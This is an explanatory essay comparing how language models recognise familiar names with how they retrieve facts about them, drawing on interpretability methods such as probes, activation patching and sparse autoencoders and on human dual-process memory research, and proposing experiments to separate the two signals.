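# Name Familiarity and Fact Retrieval Inside Language Models

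## Recognising a name and retrieving a fact about it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns many facts from the enormous body of writing it is trained on, and it can answer questions about them without looking anything up. It also gives wrong answers just as fluently. Researchers call these hallucinations, and many have asked whether the model's internal state contains a usable warning before the answer appears. The two obvious candidates are a sign that the name in the question was rare or absent in the training text and a sign that the model cannot produce the fact. These two conditions usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

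A model can recognise a name without being able to retrieve a particular fact about the person, and the reverse may also be possible. The name Marie Curie is very common in the training data of any current model, and the model will give Warsaw as her place of birth. Her name is just as familiar when the question is about her maternal grandmother's maiden name, but the model may be unable to answer. Few texts mention Roy Sullivan, an American park ranger, and nearly all of those that do mention him because lightning struck him seven times. A model could fail to recognise his name as that of a known person and still retrieve the number seven.

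The fact that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw has three parts: a subject (Marie Curie), a relation (place of birth) and an attribute (Warsaw). Familiarity concerns only the subject. Retrieval is the computation that brings the attribute to the place where the answer is produced, and it depends on both the subject and the relation. The name can be familiar or unfamiliar, and retrieval can succeed or fail, so there are four combinations.

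| | The model can retrieve the attribute | The model cannot retrieve the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Marie Curie's place of birth. It should answer. | The maiden name of Marie Curie's maternal grandmother. It should abstain on this point, or look it up, while still answering other questions about her. |
| **Unfamiliar name** | How often lightning struck Roy Sullivan. It should answer. | Where the novelist Ellen Litman went to university. It should abstain or look it up. |

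Abstaining here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, not refusing a harmful request. A question's place in the table depends on the model as much as on the fact. A model that relied on familiarity alone to decide whether to answer would get both mixed cases wrong. It would invent an ancestor for Curie and decline a question about Sullivan that it could have answered.

Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) included the mixed cases in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, which tests models on 14,837 questions written from Wikipedia facts. For each question, they counted how many facts in Wikipedia's article summaries concerned the subject, and how many concerned both the subject and the relation. They split the questions at the median of each count, 12 for the subject and 5 for the pair. If a subject has at most 12 recorded facts and more than 5 of them concern one relation, that relation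 makes up at least half of the record, as with Roy Sullivan. On such questions, the Llama 2 and GPT models, working from memory, were right at least as often as a keyword search found a passage containing the answer. The same was true for prominent subjects with rarely mentioned relations, but there the search succeeded less than 60% of the time, so it was easier to match. Where both counts were low, even GPT-4 struggled. GPT-3.5, for example, answered that Litman studied at Stanford, when the correct answer was the University of Pittsburgh. Wikipedia counts only approximate what a model has absorbed, so these results are evidence about behaviour, not internal signals.

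*Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) scored the two abilities directly in a smaller test. A Qwen model averaged 0.72 on questions about the identity of 19 companies, such as their ticker symbols, and 0.42 on questions about their past annual revenue. Models can also fail to distinguish real names from invented ones. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names.

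### Familiar, retrievable, true

A model can recognise a name and retrieve a strongly associated answer that is false. Texts often pair Barack Obama with Chicago, because he worked and taught there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, point out that a model can draw on this link to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", when the answer is Honolulu. They call this an associated hallucination, and contrast it with a model that gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing. To classify real cases, they blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Of 8,787 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, 1,406 depended on the name more than the average correct answer did.

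A model can also answer correctly without retrieving the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that gives Sweden as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace. The model may have stored the fact, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name.

A model can also encode a fact without being able to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it at the end of the Wikipedia passage it came from, and as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, one direction asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the other asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter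 to a third without writing out their reasoning first. This standard is strict, since failing in one direction counts as failing to recall the fact, but Gemini 3 Pro's recall also fell much more than its encoding on less-viewed pages. Between the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of pages, encoding fell from 99.5% to 94.5%, while recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise missed. Whether a fact is retrievable therefore depends on the question and on how much computation the model uses to answer it.

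Studies do not always separate recognising a name from retrieving a fact about it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) scores how well models recognise a person's name, but counts a name as recognised only when the model produces a specific, correct fact about the person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) label an entity "known" if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it gets them all wrong. They acknowledge that a model might guess, or might get the chosen attributes wrong but know others. An internal signal that tracks such labels could therefore reflect familiarity, retrieval, or a mix of the two.

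### What happens inside the model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Names often take several: Llama 3.1 70B needs four for "Colosseum", as *PatchLens* (2026) notes. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and that vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it wholesale. They add to it, in two steps that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes, in slightly different notation, as

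x′ = x + attention(x)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

where x is the residual stream entering the layer. The attention step consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head gives weights to the current and earlier token positions and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current position. This is how something about "Curie" can reach the end of a question. The MLP step (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a contribution of its own in proportion to the strength of the response.

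Researchers usually take readings at the entity point, the last token of the name, or the prompt point, the last token of the whole question. The choice matters because information moves only forwards through the text. In "Marie Curie was born in the city of", a reading at "Curie" can reflect the name but not the requested attribute, because the model has not yet processed the words that ask for it. A reading at the prompt point can reflect both.

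### Four tools and a score

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors. It computes a weighted sum, w·x + b, and converts it into a probability, such as the probability that a name is famous. If the probe works on names it was not fitted to, the vectors contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), probes on four Polish models separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 sampled answers, a third of which were about invented athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstaining, but with the same prompt Gemma 4 12B declined in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes.

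Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, for instance one with a known song and one with an unknown song, then copies the internal vector at one layer and position from the first run into the second and watches the output. A common measure is the share of the difference that the copy restores:

recovered = (patched − unpatched) ÷ (source − unpatched)

Each term is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers. A value of 1 means this vector alone restored the original prediction. The method locates components that matter for the contrast between those two prompts, and a different pair of prompts can identify different components. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results also vary with the choice of metric and with how much of the model one copies at a time.

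Individual neurons tend to fire for unrelated inputs, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder addresses this problem. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for each direction it uses. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept. Ferrando and colleagues found latents that fire mainly on known or mainly on unknown entities. Researchers have to infer what a latent stands for from the inputs that activate it, so its label is an interpretation, and the rebuilt vector only approximates the original.

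Steering tests such an interpretation by adding a direction d to the residual stream, x + αd, where α sets the size of the push. In Ferrando and colleagues' study, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but made up an answer when pushed along the known-entity direction. This shows that the direction can change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction ordinarily does, because the pushes were around twice the length of the residual-stream vector. Ferrando and colleagues also pushed along randomly chosen latents for comparison, which was sensible because a push that large might disrupt the model in any direction.

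Much of the evidence on internal signals is reported as AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three famous names have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three invented names have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of a famous name and an invented one, the famous name scores higher in eight, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

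A score means little unless the reader knows which groups of answers were compared. On Llama 3 8B, Cheang and colleagues found that existing methods scored about 0.86–0.93 at separating correct answers from hallucinations with no strong link to the name, but only 0.48–0.69 at separating them from associated hallucinations, which do have a strong link. The right baseline is also not always 0.5. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and then picked the best-scoring layer, one shuffle in twenty still reached about 0.70–0.74.

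### Two signals, or one strength with two thresholds?

The two-signals hypothesis says that a model has separate signals for familiarity and answerability. The familiarity signal depends on the subject. The answerability signal predicts whether the model will answer a particular question correctly, so it depends on the relation as well. The simplest alternative is that the model has a single signal that gets stronger with exposure to the subject. On this view, the model recognises the name once the signal passes a low threshold, and can retrieve the subject's attributes once it passes a higher one.

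If each name has a single strength, the higher threshold, the one for retrieving a fact, has to vary by relation and be lower for a birthplace than for a grandmother's maiden name. Otherwise a model that could retrieve Curie's birthplace could also retrieve her grandmother's maiden name. This version still makes two risky predictions. If Curie's name is stronger than Sullivan's, the model must be able to retrieve for Curie any relation it can retrieve for Sullivan. It should also retrieve nothing about a name too weak to register as familiar. Reliable exceptions to either prediction would count against this version, and the questions about rare subjects with one frequent relation are a good place to look for them.

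A subtler alternative is harder to dismiss. The model might store a separate strength for each pair of subject and relation, and a subject's familiarity might be the total of its strengths. Sullivan would then have one strong link and a small total, while Curie would have a huge total and some very weak links. This one mechanism would fill all four cells of the table. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether there are two mechanisms, and neither can a correlation between the two readings, since more exposure to a name tends to raise both. Showing that there are two would take one intervention that changes familiarity without changing retrieval, and another that does the opposite.

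A signal that predicts retrieval is different from retrieval, so it matters which of the two has changed. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on new facts and compared their answers with their yes-or-no judgments of whether they could answer. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but in six of them the judgments became worse predictors of which questions the model would get right.

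## How memory research separates familiarity from recall

Psychologists were trying to separate familiarity from recall in people long before language models existed. A person can be certain of having seen a face and still be unable to say whose it is. In the standard example, from Mandler's *Recognizing* (1980), a passenger on a bus sees a man who looks familiar, wonders whether he knows him from work or television, and eventually realizes he is the butcher from the supermarket. The passenger can notice the man through familiarity alone but has to retrieve a memory to identify him.

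Mandler traced familiarity and retrieval to different kinds of learning. Repeated encounters with a word or a face bind its own features together, which makes it familiar. Retrieval depends on links to other things, such as the link between the butcher and his shop. In an experiment Mandler and two colleagues published in 1969, people sorted unrelated words into categories of their own choosing. The number of categories they used predicted how many words they could recall, but at first it had little relation to how well they recognised the words. Over the next five weeks, its relation to recognition grew much stronger. Mandler proposed that familiarity fades faster than the links do, so to recognise a word, people increasingly had to check whether they could retrieve it.

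In a related model from 1971, people immediately accept an item if its familiarity is high or reject it if its familiarity is low, and search their memory only when it is in between. Mandler thought that judging familiarity and searching memory normally happen at the same time. In a language model, familiarity might decide whether retrieval happens, or the two might run in parallel.

Theories of this kind are called dual-process theories. *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviews thirty years of research on them. Psychologists in this field usually call the second process recollection, the retrieval of specific details about an item, such as where or when it appeared. Most of their experiments test memory of a recent event, such as whether a word was on a list, rather than general knowledge, such as a birthplace. The comparison with language models is therefore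 an analogy, in which the word corresponds to the subject and the list it came from corresponds to the attribute.

### Three ways to measure the two processes

The simplest way to separate familiarity from recall is to ask people which one they are experiencing. In the remember/know procedure, which Endel Tulving introduced in 1985, people answer "remember" if they can recall some detail of seeing the item and "know" if they are sure they saw it but recall no such detail. Yonelinas (2001), in *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence*, used the procedure with 18 students, who read some words with full attention and others while doing a number task. They later answered "remember" to 45% of the words they had read with full attention and 29% of the others. The figures for "know" were 38% and 45%.

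Distraction seems to have made the words more familiar, but that is an artefact. Someone who recollects a word has no chance to answer "know", even if the word is also familiar. If R is the share of "remember" answers and K the share of "know" answers, the correction is

F = K ÷ (1 − R)

where F is familiarity. The averages give 0.38 ÷ 0.55 = 0.69 with full attention and 0.45 ÷ 0.71 = 0.63 with divided attention, so familiarity in fact fell slightly.

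Confidence ratings avoid the need for introspection. The same students rated each word from 1 (sure it was new) to 6 (sure it was old). If only a rating of 6 counts as "old", they accepted 49% of the words studied with full attention and 2% of the new ones. The figures rise to 65% and 5% if 5 also counts, and to 76% and 13% if 4 does too. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC.

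The shape of the ROC curve matters as well as the area under it. If old and new words differ only in familiarity, and familiarity follows two bell curves of equal width, the ROC curve is symmetrical. Real curves are usually lopsided, with the left end pushed up. Yonelinas explains this by proposing that recollection either succeeds or fails, and that people are highly confident when it succeeds. Recollection would therefore add correct answers at the strictest setting without adding false alarms.

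The third method, process dissociation, sets the two processes against each other. Yonelinas and Jacoby (1996), in *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure*, describe how Larry Jacoby first used it in 1991. People read one list of words and then heard another. In the test, these words were mixed with new ones. Under the inclusion instruction, people were to call a word old if it came from either list. Under the exclusion instruction, they were to call it old only if they had heard it, and to reject any word they recollected reading. For a word they had read, recollection leads to "old" under inclusion and to "new" under exclusion, while familiarity favours "old" in both. If the two processes are independent, the shares of read words that people call old are

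inclusion = R + F(1 − R)

exclusion = F(1 − R)

Suppose people accept 80% of the read words under inclusion and 30% under exclusion. Subtracting gives R = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Then F = 0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Familiarity is twice the exclusion score because people recollected half the words and rejected them even if they were familiar.

The estimate of familiarity depends heavily on the assumption that recollection and familiarity are independent. If people instead recollect only words that are also familiar, inclusion equals F and exclusion equals F − R, so the same scores give F = 0.80. If no word is ever both recollected and familiar, F is 0.30. R is 0.50 in all three cases. Independence would also fail in a language model if a single strength underlay both recognizing a name and retrieving facts about it, because every name with a retrievable attribute would then also be familiar.

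A second difficulty is that the instructions can change how willing people are to say "old". In a later experiment by Yonelinas, people called 19% of new words "old" under inclusion but only 11% under exclusion. Part of the difference between the two conditions therefore came from caution rather than recollection. Yonelinas and Jacoby compared two ways to correct for this. One treats every false alarm as a guess, and the other assumes that some new words are familiar enough to be mistaken for old ones. They preferred the second, but their main advice was to design experiments in which the false alarm rates do not differ between conditions.

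In Yonelinas's experiments, the three methods gave almost identical estimates and mostly agreed on what changes each process. This is good evidence that they measure something in common, but it doesn't show that their assumptions always hold. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reported that estimates of familiarity shifted with the mix of test items and with divided attention, which should not happen if familiarity is automatic. Jacoby (1998) found in *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory* that the process-dissociation method worked when people retrieved words directly, but that its assumptions failed when they first generated a candidate and then judged whether they recognised it.

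### Names that become famous overnight

The best-known experiments on familiar names also put the two processes in opposition. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had students read a list of names and later judge which names in a longer list were famous. To make the students rely on familiarity, they chose famous names that most students would recognise without being able to say why the person was famous, such as Minnie Pearl and Christopher Wren. The other names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, were not famous. Some students read the first list while also listening for three odd numbers in a row in a stream of digits.

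In the first experiment, with 64 students, the distracted group later picked out 43% of the names they had read, compared with 65% for the group with full attention. But reading an ordinary name made both groups more likely to call it famous, by about the same amount. Students with full attention called 25% of the ordinary names they had read famous, compared with 13% of new ones. For distracted students, the figures were 25% and 14%.

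In the second experiment, none of the names on the first list were famous, and the 40 students knew this before they judged which names were famous. A student who recollected reading a name on that list could be certain that the person was not famous, but one who found the name familiar without recollecting why would be tempted to call the person famous.

| Attention while reading | Called famous: ordinary names read earlier | Called famous: new ordinary names |
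|---|---|---|
| Full | 19% | 31% |
| Divided | 27% | 17% |

Having read a name earlier made students with full attention less likely to mistakenly call it famous, but made students with divided attention more likely to do so. A third experiment divided attention only during the fame test and found the same reversal. The distracted students called 28% of the names they had read famous and 14% of the new ones, compared with 13% and 18% for students with full attention. Distraction can therefore interfere with using a memory as well as with forming it.

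A weakness of the third experiment is that it excluded 11 students, more than a third of the distracted group, for missing too many runs of digits. Students who did poorly on the digits behaved more like those with full attention. Jacoby and colleagues also concluded that distraction had no effect on familiarity, which is probably too strong, since Yonelinas later found a small drop. Distraction still affects recollection much more than familiarity.

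A language model might make the same mistake. If its training text included a long list of obscure people, the model might treat their names as well known unless it could also retrieve where the names came from.

### What the feeling of knowing is based on

People who cannot recall an answer often have a sense of whether they know it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, and it predicts later recall and recognition better than chance, though far from perfectly. It is the closest human counterpart to an answerability signal.

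One explanation for the feeling of knowing is that memory contains a monitor that detects whether the answer is stored. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to looking up a file's name in a computer's directory without opening the file. The feeling would then be separate from retrieval, and could be right even when retrieval goes wrong.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, argued instead that an early feeling of knowing reflects familiarity with the terms of the question rather than early access to the answer. They gave people arithmetic problems, some of them many times, and asked them to judge quickly whether they knew the answer. *Knowing we know before we know* later repeated the task while recording brain activity.

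In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe varied the familiarity of the question separately from the ease of retrieving the answer. People learned pairs of words in which one word was the cue for the other. Rating the cue for pleasantness beforehand made it more familiar, which raised people's feeling of knowing but not their recall. When they generated the answer word themselves instead of reading it, their recall rose but their feeling of knowing did not. The results were less clear in a third experiment, on general-knowledge questions, where making either the cue or the answer more familiar raised the feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe ran a fourth experiment to try to fix problems with the third.

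Koriat proposes that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it. They might think of a first letter, a related place or a complete but wrong answer, and their feeling of knowing grows with how much comes to mind and how easily. They have no separate way of checking whether any of it is right. In Koriat's example, someone asked for the tiny principality between France and Spain answers "Liechtenstein". The correct answer is Andorra, but "Liechtenstein" could produce just as strong a feeling of knowing. The equivalent in a language model would be confidence that rises with consistent wrong answers.

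The two explanations are compatible. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) proposed that familiarity with the question acts early, and that what comes to mind matters later, but only if the question was familiar enough to prompt a search.

These accounts suggest looking in different places in a language model. Familiarity with the name should already be present at the entity point, but partial retrieval could appear only later, for instance at the prompt point. Finding a signal at the prompt point does not show that it depends on retrieval, because it could still come entirely from the familiar wording of the question. A model might also have something like a directory, which would be the most useful of the three. To show that it does, a researcher would need to find a signal that stays accurate when retrieval fails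 or produces the wrong answer.

### One strength can look like two processes

Many of these results also have a simpler explanation. John Dunn and others have argued that remember/know judgments can come from a single memory strength with two thresholds. People answer "know" when the strength passes only the lower threshold and "remember" when it passes both. Lopsided ROC curves do not rule this out. Yonelinas acknowledges that they also arise when a single strength varies more among old items than among new ones, which would happen if people learned some words on a list much better than others.

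John Wixted takes a middle position. He accepts that recollection and familiarity are different, but argues that people usually combine them into one overall strength before giving a yes-or-no answer. Defenders of dual-process theory reply that single-strength models fit many tests of individual items but do worse when people must say which list a word came from or which word it was paired with. The butcher-on-the-bus example does not settle the matter either. Tunney, Mullett and colleagues, in *Does the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon require a dual-process explanation?*, call it a rhetorical device.

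A dissociation is a result in which some change affects one ability and not another. A dissociation alone does not show that the two abilities depend on different processes. Suppose that a model's abilities to recognise a name and to give the person's birthplace both depend on a single strength, which grows with each mention of the name. The results might look like these invented figures.

| Mentions in training | Recognises the name | Gives the birthplace |
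|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 2% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 60% |

Going from 10 to 100 mentions mostly improves recognition, and going from 100 to 1,000 mostly improves retrieval. A single strength can explain all six numbers, because recognition is almost perfect before retrieval improves much. A researcher who saw both comparisons might still report a double dissociation, in which each ability changes without the other.

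State-trace analysis is a stricter test. The researcher plots one ability against the other, with a point for each condition. If both depend on a single strength, and neither ever gets worse as it grows, the points must lie on one curve, of any shape, that never slopes downwards. If the example also included names with only 10 mentions, all of which give the birthplace, the model might recognise 60% of them and give the right birthplace for 40%. Recognition would then be lower, and retrieval higher, than for the names with 100 mentions. A single strength per name could not produce that pattern, except through noise.

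For the same reason, Schwartz and Metcalfe's first two experiments are more informative than an ordinary dissociation. Generating the answers led to better recall than rating the cues did, but to a weaker feeling of knowing. A single memory strength could not easily produce both differences. But people judged only the answers they had failed to recall, which complicates the comparison. Generating answers raised recall, so it also changed which questions were left to judge.

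In state-trace analysis, even if the points lie on one curve, there may be two processes that the experiment failed to separate. Dunn applied the method to published remember/know experiments and found little that required more than one underlying strength, but this does not prove that there is only one. If the points do not lie on one curve, there cannot be a single strength per name, but a single mechanism could still store a separate strength for each relation.

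### Classic memory experiments on language models

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports seven classic memory experiments run on language models, mainly GPT-4.1. The most relevant one tests the fan effect, in which facts about a thing become harder to recognise as people learn more facts about it. The researchers gave the model pairs of invented objects and locations, with each object and location appearing in between 1 and 20 pairs, then tested whether it could distinguish these pairs from new combinations of the same objects and locations. Because both parts of a new combination are familiar, familiarity alone would lead the model to mistake it for a pair it had been given.

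The model recognised 97.0% of studied pairs when each item appeared once and 98.8% when each appeared 20 times, but the share of new combinations it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. Cao and colleagues also measured how strongly the model preferred "old" to "new". For new combinations, its average preference moved from strongly favouring "new" to roughly neutral, while for studied pairs it still firmly favoured "old". They suggest that the evidence from familiar parts adds up, as some theories of human familiarity predict. In one of the human studies they use for comparison, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairs per item went from one to four, with no consistent fall in correct recognition.

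The figure for 20 pairs per item is puzzling because Cao and colleagues report using 20 objects and 20 locations at each level. Pairing each object with 20 locations would use up all 400 possible combinations and leave no new ones to test. But errors began to increase at three pairs per item, so the trend does not depend on the final figure alone. False alarms also rose from 12.7% to 64.9% during the test, as the prompt grew longer, while recognition of studied pairs again stayed high.

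The other experiments resembled human memory in some ways and differed in others. In one, the model was given lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and then tested on a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 11.4% of these words, compared with 5.3% of other new words. The smaller Llama and Mistral models accepted none. Longer lists made recognition worse, as they often do in people. But replacing people and places with nonsense strings reduced accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.8%. The model also recognised every word in a 12-word list regardless of position, whereas people recall the middle of a list less well.

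These experiments concern facts in the prompt, which the model can consult while it answers. Retrieving a fact learned in training may work differently. Still, the experiments show that a model can mistake a combination of familiar parts for a fact it has seen, even when the correct facts are in the prompt.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, studied something closer to the feeling of knowing. They asked models factual questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 92.7% of the questions right and said it knew the answer 96.3% of the time. Its two sets of responses agreed on 90.7% of questions, which sounds impressive until one notices that always saying yes would have scored 92.7%. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from signal detection theory that corrects for a general tendency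 to say yes:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model marked as answerable, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that it marked as answerable. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the model's yes-or-no responses are uninformative. Gemini scored 0.68, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 despite a lower agreement rate of 81.9%.

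Park and colleagues also trained smaller models to judge their own knowledge better. To check that the models were not just responding to familiar questions, they first taught the models fictional facts and found that the improvement extended to those facts. This rules out familiarity from the original training as the explanation, but learning a fictional fact also makes the names in it familiar. A complete control would need names that are just as familiar but have no fact attached.

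Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, propose adding a feeling of knowing to language models as a separate step before the models start to answer. They translate psychological theories of monitoring into algorithms but have not tested the algorithms.

### A proposed experiment with trained names

A proposed experiment could adapt process dissociation to supply the missing control. A researcher would invent several hundred names and train a model on new texts that contain some of them. For one group of names, the texts would say where each person lives, in Lisbon or one of several other cities. A second group would appear equally often but with no facts about the people, for instance in lists of people at a meeting. The researcher would leave a final group out of the training texts.

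Under the inclusion instruction, the model should say yes to any name it has encountered. The exclusion instruction is the same, except that the model should say no if the person lives in Lisbon. If it said yes to 80% of the Lisbon names under inclusion and 30% under exclusion, the equations would again give R = 0.50 and F = 0.60.

Unlike most human experiments, this one could check both numbers. To check R, the researcher could ask a fresh copy of the model where each person lives. It should answer "Lisbon" for about half of the Lisbon names, after allowing for guesses. To check F, the researcher could use the names that the model had seen without a city. If these are as familiar as the Lisbon names, the model should accept 60% of them under both instructions. A rate of 80% would suggest that the model retrieves cities only for names that are already familiar. Different rates under the two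 instructions would show that the wording had changed how readily the model said yes in general.

A researcher could also adapt the false fame experiment to language models. They would train a model on a list of invented people and a statement that none of them is famous, then ask it whether each listed name, and some unseen names, are famous. The model would have to answer immediately in one condition and could reason in writing first in the other. If reasoning helps the model retrieve the statement, it should call listed names famous more often than unseen names when it answers immediately, and less often than unseen names when it reasons first. Answering immediately is only loosely comparable to divided attention, because the model has no second task.

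Several assumptions behind the human methods fail or are doubtful for a language model. Remember/know judgments are the least suitable, because they rely on people reporting their own experience. A model trained on human writing can produce "I remember reading about her" whether or not it has retrieved anything. Jacoby's distinction between conscious and automatic memory has no established equivalent in a model, so R can mean only that the model retrieved the city and used it.

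Even that can go wrong, because a model might retrieve Lisbon but fail to follow the exclusion instruction, which the equations would count as a failure to retrieve. To measure how often this happens, the researcher could put each person's city in the prompt and count how many Lisbon names the model still accepts. Models also differ greatly in their general tendency to answer yes. In Park and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B reported knowing the answer only 14.6% of the time, although it answered 53.7% of the questions correctly.

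Finally, a model could pass the exclusion test without being able to produce the city. The instruction mentions Lisbon, so the model only has to recognise that the name and the city belong together. A model that had learned to verify this pairing but not yet to generate the city would therefore appear to have retrieved it. Asking "Where does this person live?" would test whether the model can produce the city without being given it.

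## Internal signals that a name is familiar

Researchers can look for name familiarity in a language model's activations as well as in its answers, whereas psychologists have to infer it from people's answers and confidence ratings. Ferrando and colleagues did this in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, by searching for sparse autoencoder latents that are active on familiar names and inactive on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse.

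They took names from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. For each name they asked the model for several attributes, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got none right, and dropped the rest.

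They then recorded which latents were active at the entity point in every layer. The autoencoders set any latent below a learned threshold to exactly zero, so each one is either active or not. A latent's separation score for known names is

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

where f_known is the share of known names on which the latent is active and f_unknown is the share of unknown names. A latent that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. The score for unknown names is the same difference with the sign reversed.

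A latent could score highly on players because it responds to something specific to basketball. To find more general latents, Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest. They would choose a latent that scores 0.5 on all four types over one that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on cities. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

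In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The most general latents were also in the middle layers. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. In examples from Gemma 2 2B, the chosen known-entity latent is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent is active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered titles are made of ordinary words, so the latents seem to respond to the whole name and not just to rare words in it.

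As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on 283 songs that came out after the end of their training data.

| Share of new songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity latent did not activate on nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent, so the two latents are not opposite ends of one scale. An inactive unknown-entity latent is therefore poor evidence that the model knows a name.

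### Familiarity or successful retrieval?

The main objection to this search is that its labels sort names by whether the model retrieved facts about them. When retrieval and familiarity differ, the search therefore favours latents that track retrieval rather than familiarity.

Dropping the names in between makes this worse. For cities, the attributes were country, population, elevation and coordinates. A model might recognise a city and name its country but get all the numbers wrong, and the city would then be dropped because it has only one correct answer. Yet names that are familiar but hard to retrieve facts about are the most useful for telling the two signals apart.

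The new songs avoid the labelling problem because their release dates determine their status. But the model is unfamiliar with them and has no facts about them to retrieve, so a familiarity signal and a retrieval signal would respond to them in the same way. The latents cannot be a signal about one particular attribute, at least when the name comes before the rest of the question.

A better rule would label names by the model's exposure to them in training. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) does this by treating entities from well-known fiction as familiar and newly invented ones as unfamiliar, regardless of what facts the model can produce about them. This rule's weakness is that exposure must be estimated from how widely known the fiction is, because the training text is not available.

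Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents merely register how predictable a token is. After "12 Angry", the word "Men" is easy to predict, while the last token of an unfamiliar title usually is not. They compared each latent's activation with the probability the model assigned to the token on ordinary web text. They found correlations of at most 0.067 in the three models and concluded that predictability alone cannot explain the latents.

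This is more convincing for the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, whose correlation was zero, than for the known-entity latent, whose correlation was 0.067. The known-entity latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a latent that is so rarely active can have only a small correlation with a quantity that varies across all tokens. If the latent is treated as simply on or off, the gap in predictability between the tokens that activate it and the rest, in standard deviations, is

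gap = r ÷ √(p(1 − p))

where r is the correlation and p is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. With r = 0.067 and p = 0.006, the gap is about 0.87 standard deviations, which is large. The tokens that activate the known-entity latent are therefore probably much more predictable than average. That need not count against it as a familiarity signal, since a model finds a name predictable partly because it has seen the name often.

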